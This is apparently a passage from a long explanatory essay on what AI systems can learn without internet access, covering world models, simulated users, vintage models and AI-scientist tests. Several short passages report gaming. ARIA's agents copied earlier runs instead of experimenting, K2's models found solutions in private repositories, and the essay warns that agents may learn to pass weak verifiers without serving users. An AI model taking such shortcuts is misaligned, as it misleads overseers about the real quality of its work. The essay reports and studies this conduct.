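Instead of writing a simulator by hand, engineers can train a world model on video and let a policy practise inside it. Dreamer 4 used this approach with Minecraft. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a more general world model that generates environments, such as a street or a forest, that a user or an AI agent can explore, without anyone programming the objects in them.

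*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A reward model based on Gemini, Google's language model, scored the attempts, and the agent then trained on them. Its scores rose on nearly all of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The skills therefore carried over from one kind of generated world to another, but the test didn't involve a physical robot.

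A learned simulator can be wrong about anything its recordings don't cover. If engineers trained one on the hospital robot's two journeys, it would have no data on what lies behind the unmarked doors. It might show a convincing corridor that leads straight to the clinic, and the policy would learn to use it even if the real building had no such corridor. Practice can still help despite such errors. Dreamer 4 got better at the actual game by practising in an imperfect world model.

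A world model could generate thousands of near-collisions for training a driving policy, which nobody could safely stage on a public road. But suppose a company trains the world model on driving recordings from a city where it never snows. The model may still generate a realistic snowy street if its training data included other videos of snow, but the simulated cars may brake as if the road were dry. A driving policy trained in that simulation would then learn the wrong stopping distance.

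Engineers can look for such errors by replaying real recordings. They give the simulator the actions from a real journey and compare its predictions with what happened. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one measure, the average squared distance between the predicted and real states:

(1/T) Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²,

where T is the number of moments compared. If the simulated car is 0, 1 and 2 metres from its true position at three moments, the error is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7. A disconnected system could run this check on stored data. However, it covers only situations that somebody recorded, so it couldn't reveal the wrong stopping distance unless the recordings included braking on snow.

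### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Some skills depend on how people respond, and language models can imitate people cheaply. For example, a language model played the customer when K2 practised customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such imitations match real people, using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. The same agent worked through 165 tasks with customers played by 451 real people and by 31 language models.

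The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the task easier than people did. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made a mistake. Real customers often wrote only a few words and complained when things went wrong.

To compare behaviour, the researchers calculated

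100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is how often the model does something and H is how often people do it. A score of 100 means the rates are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. An overall index combined such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of people with one another.

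More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Four models that developers had trained to simulate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The automatic scoring also often disagreed with people's judgments. τ-bench checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. An agent trained with simulated customers and this kind of verifier might therefore get better at pleasing the simulated customers and passing the check without serving people better. This is an inference, because the study examined evaluation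 rather than training. The participants were also playing assigned roles with no money at stake, and some τ-bench tasks contain errors.

The problem also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. The simulators failed to reproduce some common human behaviours and produced others that real users didn't show. Combining two simulators with different weaknesses was a first step towards closing the gap.

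Simulated people are still useful for practising procedures, such as looking up an order before changing it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons and then testing a smaller set of tasks with real people. They also suggest improving simulators with recorded human conversations, which a system without internet access could store. The simulator's responses to an assistant that behaved unlike any in the recordings would still be guesses.

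## How much can be inferred from a fixed body of evidence?

A system without an internet connection can keep reasoning about its stored data for as long as its hardware runs. It may reach conclusions that nobody has drawn from those data, if they contain the necessary evidence and the system can extract it in a reasonable time. Much of the debate about how much a system could infer this way concerns a thought experiment with a falling apple.

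### Three frames of a falling apple

The thought experiment comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends. This claim is weaker than many readers think, because Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might look more likely and says only that general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

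Most of the essay is a story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and people read each change as one bit. After about seven weeks they have 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which they interpret as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Further pictures arrive ten years apart, and by the third, physicists have worked out much of how those objects move. To guard against chance patterns, they show some researchers only the first 32 rows of a picture and test their theories on the other 224. The method is sound, but it succeeds in the story because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. His physicists also already know calculus, geometry and centuries of earlier physics.

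Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, discards programs that disagree with the data so far, and predicts using the rest. Suppose two programs fit the frames equally well, one using Newton's theory and one using Einstein's. If Einstein's takes 3 more bits, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of Newton's. If it takes 20 more, the odds are about a million to 1.

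No computer can carry out this procedure in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will finish. An ideal reasoner would easily meet the "under consideration" standard, because it considers every program and so has considered general relativity before it sees the apple. The disagreement is therefore about how highly the theory would rank.

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what can be inferred. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can narrow the possibilities by a factor of about a million. But an uncompressed colour image of a million pixels contains 24 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the basic equations of physics. The important question is therefore whether those bits depend on the law that the reasoner is trying to find, not how many there are.

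### What the frames leave open

Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second, and a metre at the apple's distance spans 1,000 pixels. In three frames the apple is 100, 115 and 141 pixels below the top of the image. It moved 15 pixels and then 26, so its movement per frame grew by 11 pixels. This second difference is

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = a·s / f²,

where a is the acceleration, s is the number of pixels per metre and f is the number of frames per second. The reasoner sees only the left side of the equation, and many combinations on the right give the same result.

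| Situation | Acceleration (m/s²) | Frames per second | Pixels per metre | Second difference (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling on Earth | 9.8 | 30 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Falling on the Moon | 1.6 | 12 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Falling on Jupiter | 24.8 | 30 | 400 | 11 |
| Released in an accelerating spaceship | 9.8 | 30 | 1,000 | 11 |

The reasoner in the thought experiment doesn't know how big apples are, which could rule out Jupiter, or what the frame rate is, which could rule out the Moon. It also can't tell whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly. A fourth frame would provide a first check of this.

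Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is much harder. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by a fraction of about gR/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. This comes to 9.8 × 6.4 million / (300 million)², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is less than a nanometre, which is less than a millionth of a pixel. Averaging could reduce random errors, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of frames. A millionfold improvement would take a trillion frames, or about 1,000 years of video, and would not remove steady errors such as air resistance.

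A computational physicist who writes as titotal made the best-known reply to Yudkowsky. He argues against a stronger version of the claim, in which three frames would make Newton's law of gravity one of the leading hypotheses, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. He acknowledges that the passage can be read in other ways.

His main point is that a falling apple gives no sign that masses attract each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance over ten times smaller because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than this. On video the apples simply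 fall side by side, as they would if the ground pulled on everything equally or if the room were accelerating upwards. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind, rather than by watching ordinary scenes more closely. titotal concludes that an AI could deduce the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but could not deduce them without those experiments.

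Several readers thought titotal had underestimated the reasoner. One argued that it isn't strange to assume the universe extends beyond the edge of the picture, and that large unseen bodies follow naturally once somebody thinks of attraction. Another pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same force in weak gravity, so even a reasoner that had established Newton's formula would have no evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's. Its preference would depend on which theory is simpler to state. Einstein's central equation is short, but it relies on a lot of geometry. titotal replied that the theory looks natural to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and special relativity, which three pictures of an apple don't reveal.

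Simplicity is also hard to judge because a program that reproduces the frames has to describe a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera that turns light into numbers, as well as the laws of physics. Those details may take many more bits than the laws, so the shortest program that fits might combine the wrong laws with a simpler camera. For example, titotal asked readers to look for clues to relativity in two pictures, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

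Still, the video may hold one useful hint. If two different objects fall side by side, their acceleration doesn't depend on their mass. Newton's theory includes this as an unexplained coincidence, while Einstein made it the starting point of his. A webcam could check it to about one part in a thousand, as precisely as Newton did with pendulums. That is enough reason to consider a theory in which gravity and acceleration are the same thing, but not enough to believe it. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible in this weak sense, and titotal is right that a reasoner couldn't do much with a hypothesis it couldn't confirm.

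### Conclusions that take too long to reach

A reasoner can also have all the evidence it needs and still fail to find the answer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between everything that follows from some data and the part that a real system could work out. If somebody with three siblings mentions only that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third, because the data don't contain it. The paper's example of a computational limit is a salesman who has to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A map contains all the information needed, but just 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and checking them all at a billion a second would take almost two years.

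The essay says that a couple of hundred cities would keep any computer busy for longer than the life of the universe. This is true of checking every route, but specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. A better method can make a seemingly hopeless calculation practical, although nobody has found one that is fast on every possible map. Breaking modern encryption is probably a better example of an impractical calculation, because the designers avoid structure that makes shortcuts possible.

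The essay's broader argument is that a superintelligence with no knowledge is impossible. To see a changing pattern of red pixels as a turning apple, a system needs some idea of how light and objects behave, and it must have learned this or had it built in. Each idea makes the next one easier to reach, so a system that starts from nothing needs a lot of data and many steps before it can learn quickly. The essay doesn't prove how many steps are necessary, but its argument fits Finzi and colleagues' findings on learners with limited computation. The argument also makes the apple example a poor model of an AI system without internet access, because a system with a stored physics library could read about Cavendish's experiment instead of looking for the same information in a video.

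### Why precise forecasts run out

Even a system that knows the right laws can't always predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. An initial error e₀ then becomes

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

after t days, and the forecast remains useful until the error reaches some limit E. Solving for t gives 2 log₂(E/e₀) days.

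If a forecast's error doubles every two days, a forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and becomes useless at 3.2 degrees lasts ten days. Measuring the starting temperature 1,000 times more precisely adds 2 log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds about 20 more. To last a year, the forecast would have to start with an error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than 3.2 degrees, which no thermometer could achieve.

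The example is generous, since errors in small features of the real atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. A more intelligent forecaster can learn more from existing measurements but can't recover differences that no instrument recorded. Averages are easier to predict than individual events. A disconnected system could confidently predict from old records that Berlin will be warmer next July than next January, but not whether it will rain there on 14 July.

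### A model that stops in 1930

Researchers can use vintage models to test how much a real model infers from fixed evidence, because they know what text the model was trained on and what people discovered later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

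For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on recent web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. That gap roughly halved when they removed questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930. A model therefore seems to learn universal structure nearly as well from old text as from new text, and about half the gap in contingent information came from things that nobody could have known in 1930.

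The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the condition of the text and the subjects it covers. Software transcribed the scanned pages and often garbled them. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical works and found that the quality of the transcription greatly affected how much the models learned. For a given amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

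A harder test was whether vintage models, whose training text predates the digital computer, could learn to program. The researchers used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, and put a few example programs in the prompt. A model got credit for an exercise if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than their modern twins, though their results improved slowly with model size.

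Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes words by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "mjqqt". The model had to write the decoding function, which it did by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because the model had 100 attempts and only needed to change one character, but it could not have memorised the solution from old books.

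The researchers also tested whether talkie could anticipate the future by measuring the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930 than to earlier ones, with a marked drop for the 1950s and 1960s and little further change after that. This pattern would be expected if old text helps more with predicting the near future than the distant future. But some later text had slipped into the training data and given talkie information about the Roosevelt presidency and the United Nations, so part of its apparent foresight may have come from that text.

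In April 2026 the researchers planned to release a larger model that summer, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. In September their website still described the larger model as planned, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie among the largest models of its kind.

Other vintage models are at a similarly early stage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on school science questions. Even the largest historical models could recall only a modest fraction of events from before their cutoff dates. Another vintage model, Mr. Chatterbox, got a single question right (0.2%). GPT-1900, the model from Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, raises concerns about both its training text and how it learned to follow instructions. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that it was taught to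 do so with answers that modern language models had written freely. Those answers could carry modern ideas, so an apparent discovery by the finished model would be hard to interpret. talkie has a milder form of this problem, because its developers used two versions of Claude to teach it conversation.

The choice of test can also change how good a vintage model looks. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past. When it compared the probabilities that models assigned to the correct answers, talkie did best in every category. But on another set of scores, talkie got only 20 to 23 on knowledge questions, while the modern models Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 94 and 98. Modern models have an unfair advantage, since they can learn about 1910 from what historians have written since. However, Qwen2.5, a modern model with 7 billion weights, scored only 25, so modern text alone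 doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Could a model rediscover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a much more ambitious experiment, which is to train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a model can draw a profound conclusion from old evidence, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data. The experiment wouldn't work with talkie, because its training data runs to the end of 1930, and people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then.

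The date makes the test easier than it may sound. Einstein had his central idea in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and he had published work based on it by 1911. A model trained on those papers would already have the idea and would need to find the mathematics. A cutoff of 1906 would also test whether the model could produce the idea.

A more general proposal, the Einstein Test, would cover other breakthroughs. A committee would choose a discovery without telling the developers which one, and assemble everything known before it. The system could ask for experiments, and experts would supply the results if the equipment of the time could have produced them. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to the historical one or better. The experts would have to describe the problem without hinting at the solution, which is difficult because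 people now know which clues mattered. Because the system could request experiments, the test would measure how well it chooses evidence as well as how well it reasons from it.

Some tests do not need a vintage model. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed asking an AI system to work out from observations of the night sky that the planets orbit the Sun, or to find laws of motion by experimenting in Minecraft. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical vocabulary and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. Removing the vocabulary makes it harder for a model to recite a memorised solution. But a modern model's training data probably includes the original solution many times, and the model may recognise the idea in different words, so a success is harder to interpret than a failure.

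In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that current language models would fail the general relativity test even with everything Einstein knew. He distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), induction (finding a general rule in many examples) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising, often from very little data). He accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but says they lack the mechanism for abduction.

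Zahavy uses general relativity as his example because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, as the theory requires. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Zahavy argues that it would more likely have added a planet than replaced Newton's theory with curved spacetime.

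Zahavy thinks Einstein got past this by imagining physical situations. Somebody in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see released objects fall to the floor, just as they do on Earth. Einstein inferred that the two situations were the same, and only then looked for equations. Zahavy suggests that to make such a leap, an AI system would need a world model in which it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and seeing what happens.

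Under Zahavy's argument, a disconnected system could still do a great deal once it has the right assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations of general relativity, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Einstein took two years to correct this mistake. Zahavy finds it plausible that a language model with Einstein's assumptions could derive the theory and find such a mistake.

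The argument is less convincing as proof that language models can't form the assumptions themselves. Zahavy relies on one discovery and on Einstein's account of how he thought, and he doesn't test a model on the task. Some of his evidence about models' weaknesses, such as their trouble with basic arithmetic, comes from 2024 papers that predate much stronger models. He also acknowledges that Einstein was motivated by a contradiction between existing theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print, and Zahavy thinks an AI system could spot such a conflict by reading. The stored evidence therefore contained a reason to look for a new theory, even though the measurements gave almost none.

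Other researchers are more open to the idea that AI systems can make discoveries through language. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that if AI systems keep producing new scientific results, this would suggest that sophisticated reasoning doesn't require an explicit world model. This claim is conditional, so it isn't evidence that AI systems can keep producing such results, but it shows how Zahavy's view could turn out to be wrong.

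*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) agrees with Zahavy that discoveries often begin with abductive guesses. It treats discoveries as facts missing from the training data and uses the Good–Turing method to estimate how much is missing. If 1,000 observations include 50 facts that appear only once, about 50/1,000, or 5%, of further observations should be facts that haven't appeared before. The estimate doesn't identify any of the missing facts. The paper places discoveries on a small "frontier" of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were true). A model that guesses boldly enough to make discoveries will also make false guesses, and it may need new evidence to tell the two apart.

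### What small models can show about large ones

We can infer more from a small model's success than from its failure. If talkie writes a correct program without having seen modern code, a model of its size can do so, and a larger one trained in the same way probably can too. If it fails to discover relativity, the evidence might have been insufficient, but the model might also have been too small to use it. A system that can't reliably recall events from its own period is unlikely to find a contradiction between two theories from that period.

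Testing models of several sizes helps distinguish these explanations. The slow improvement on Python exercises suggests that talkie's size is part of the problem, since the larger models learned from the same kind of text. But this result doesn't show how far the improvement would continue. A trend measured on one-line programs may not hold for programs of a hundred lines, where one mistake can break the whole program.

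Vintage models will also remain short of text. talkie trained on about one fifty-eighth as many tokens as were used to pre-train the largest K2 model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. To match the best modern models, a vintage model would probably have to learn more from each page, or generate much of its own practice material without letting in knowledge from after its cutoff.

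## What still requires new experiments or people?

A larger model may draw conclusions from old text that a smaller one misses, but some facts aren't in any text and can't be calculated. Cowsik and colleagues' loss formula has a separate term for this contingent information, and self-play can't reduce that term. A person can easily give a disconnected system an existing file, but if the information depends on an experiment that nobody has done, someone has to run it first.

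### Five things that come from outside

| What is missing | Example | How the system could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact nobody has measured | How deep the bedrock lies under a building site | Somebody drills a hole |
| A fact that changes | Which roads a flood has closed this morning | Regular reports or a live connection |
| Private or local knowledge | Which machine in a factory jams in humid weather | The machine's operators describe it |
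| A skill nobody has recorded | How a cheesemaker tells by touch that the curd is ready to cut | Recordings with suitable sensors, or practice on real curd |
| What a particular person wants | Whether a patient would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life | Somebody asks the patient |

An unmeasured fact belongs in this table only if calculation can't settle it. Engineers can use the known strength of steel to calculate how much weight a new bridge will carry, without overloading it. But they can't calculate the depth of the bedrock if the available maps and the laws of physics fit several depths.

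Internet access helps only with information that somebody has put online. It would probably help with the flooded roads, but not with the curd or the undrilled site. The patient may not have a settled preference until a doctor explains the choices, so someone has to talk with the patient to find out.

### Practice needs real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of those problems. In most fields, he thinks, the only source is slow and expensive contact with the real world. He therefore disagrees with the AI researchers who expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre.

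Reed observes that models are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others, and takes this as a sign that they become good at what developers let them practise. Developers build environments for this practice. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes them, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure.

For most jobs, stored text contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He adds that better sample efficiency (learning more from the same amount of data) doesn't help when there are no relevant data.

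Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because researchers inside a data centre couldn't tell whether success in a simulation meant success in the real world. SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair real software, and Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Training for a higher score could therefore produce more code that maintainers would reject. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

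Reed's more speculative argument is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet, an idea he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, how many people will buy a new product at a given price depends on choices they haven't made. Even a perfect copy of every existing record wouldn't provide the answer, so a company has to offer the product to find out.

Reed's claim that the relevant data are missing altogether is probably too strong for many tasks. A new product usually resembles older ones, and written advice can be useful even when it doesn't record the work. The language-model agents that finished Minecraft, for example, could draw on what they had learned from text. But they could also test their programs in the real game, which supports Reed's point about practice.

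### Going beyond what people know

On the forum LessWrong, bturtel argues that an AI system might reach human level by learning everything that people can teach it. To surpass people in this argument, it would have to learn something new by exploring, which means trying strategies that nobody has shown it, and by getting ground-truth feedback, which means seeing from the actual results whether those strategies worked.

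The post's examples are AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. AlphaZero fits the argument well, but AlphaFold doesn't, because it learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it performed no experiments of its own. One reader replied that humanity's existing data almost certainly contain other patterns that nobody has found, so an AI system could go at least somewhat beyond human knowledge before it needed new data.

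Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same point in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about superintelligence. They imagine a model trained to predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe would write in his journal around 1600. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the law behind its movement. The model would predict his entries better if it found that law, so training would favour any progress towards it.

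Johannes Kepler found the pattern in Brahe's data, so the records did contain it. It is less certain that training would find it. Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The example also depends on Brahe having made the measurements. A model trained on his journal could not have learned the position of a planet he never saw.

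### Getting more from each experiment

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It), Soares and Yudkowsky accept that experiments will limit how quickly an AI system can act. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

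They expect the limit to be weaker than it looks, because a better thinker needs fewer and faster experiments. Sometimes old observations already contain the answer, a quicker test is enough, or many cheap tests run at once can replace a slow, reliable one. A system could also combine several tests even though this makes the results hard to interpret, build equipment that runs experiments faster, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

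Testing several possibilities together can save a lot of work. Suppose exactly one of eight ingredients causes an allergic reaction in a blood sample. Testing them one at a time could take seven tests. Numbering them in binary, from 000 to 111, and testing mixtures takes only three. The first mixture contains every ingredient with a 1 in the first place, the second every ingredient with a 1 in the second place, and likewise for the third. If only the first and third mixtures cause a reaction, the allergen is number 101.

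An AI system, however intelligent, can't reliably identify which one of nine ingredients causes a reaction from three yes-or-no tests, because the results have only 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Each test also takes as long as the reaction does. Better planning can reduce the number of experiments and sometimes replace slow ones, but each experiment still provides limited information.

Soares and Yudkowsky use general relativity as an example of a theory that hardly needed a new test. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. The eight-year wait that Soares and Yudkowsky cite is right only if counted from his early prediction in 1911, since he completed the theory in 1915. They argue, reasonably, that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory before then because it explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. But even a faster reasoner would have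 needed someone to measure that drift first.

Some experiments can't be sped up much. Finding out which medicines slow ageing, for example, might take 60 years, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. The article reports that people on both sides of the dispute mostly agree about such delays. They disagree about how much real-world data an AI system needs before it can learn most jobs.

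### A thousand people for four months

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides shortages of data into quantity, quality and coverage. Suppose a developer has 10,000 finished spreadsheets by financial analysts. It lacks quantity if it needs more spreadsheets of the same kind, quality if it needs spreadsheets by better analysts, and coverage if it has no record of how an analyst builds a spreadsheet step by step.

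Forethought, a research organisation, considers how data might limit AI systems during a period in which they improve their own software faster and faster. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving its quality becomes harder once systems are better than the best people, since there is nobody left to copy. Coverage is also a problem, because a newly invented technique has no textbooks, tutorials or examples for models to learn from. Forethought thinks such problems will slow the process, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

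Forethought answers Reed's argument by distinguishing a trained network from the learning algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, were developed for text but also work for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore expects AI researchers to develop an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, check it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and then use it to learn ordinary jobs.

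Reed doubts that choosing the best algorithm is possible without a realistic set of problems to test it on. The history of AI partly supports Forethought, since several algorithms have worked far outside the field they came from. But AlphaZero's algorithm still had to play Go to learn it. Forethought agrees that even an excellent algorithm needs real-world data for each real-world job, so Forethought's plan doesn't work for a permanently isolated system.

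To show how quickly people could collect the data, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. It says this would give an AI system 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, since four months from each of 1,000 people is 4,000 months, or about 333 years. If each person works 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, the recordings for each job total 680,000 hours.

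Today's systems would probably need more than that for physical work. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, companies have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations, but these are not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, though *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that this practice builds on almost two decades of earlier learning. Forethought's estimate assumes that by then AI systems will learn at least as efficiently as people.

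All 333 years of recordings would also come from the same four months. Recordings of 1,000 farmers from January to April would miss the harvest in the northern hemisphere. Recordings of 1,000 architects would show many designs but not which roofs leak ten years later. The recordings would also leave out the thoughts and bodily sensations that guide the work, unless people described them or wore other sensors. With 1,000 people per job, covering 1,000 jobs would take a million volunteers.

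Collecting the recordings may be harder than using them. Forethought worries most that companies will refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. It suggests that an AI developer could pay the companies very well or train a separate model for each one, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, the first attempt to learn from the recordings wouldn't work. He expects such difficulties to add several years. Neither forecast has been tested, since nobody has an AI system that learns as efficiently as Forethought assumes.

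### Discovering the rules of invented worlds

If the missing information has to come from experiments, an AI system might be able to design them itself. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested this with an AI scientist called Albert. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) describes how Albert explored five simulated worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so Albert couldn't find them by recalling textbook science.

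Albert consists of several copies of a language model. One makes initial measurements, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses among them, and a fourth carries out the chosen experiment with the three to six instruments available in that world. If the records get too long, another copy summarises them. Albert repeats this cycle until it submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

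GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some of those rules were missed by every model ARIA tested. The newest models scored much higher than those from six months earlier, so later models may find rules that these missed.

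ARIA scored models generously. It ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model that found one, two and four rules got credit for four, though its average was 2.3. It gave no credit for partly correct rules, but it didn't penalize wrong ones. If a real scientist submitted five correct laws and ten false ones, other people would have to do a lot of checking to find the false ones.

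In some early runs, the agents looked through records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, much as K2's models had found solutions in private repositories. ARIA then isolated the runs from each other.

ARIA also gave Albert the more practical task of mixing 40 base compounds into the best possible material. The score was the material's quality, out of 100, minus a penalty for each experiment. If the penalty were 0.2 points, for example, a material of quality 90 found in 20 experiments would score 86, and one of quality 95 found in 60 would score only 83. Albert benefited surprisingly little from being able to write its own programs or remember useful strategies from earlier runs. In some runs, it got stuck for a long time writing and repairing programs.

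These tests are good evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules from experiments without looking anything up. They are weaker evidence about laboratory science, because Albert's instruments always worked and the answers came from a program that ARIA had written. A disconnected system with a real laboratory could use the same cycle, but someone would have to supply the samples and repair the equipment, and the system would have to wait for the results.

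### Can model judges replace people?

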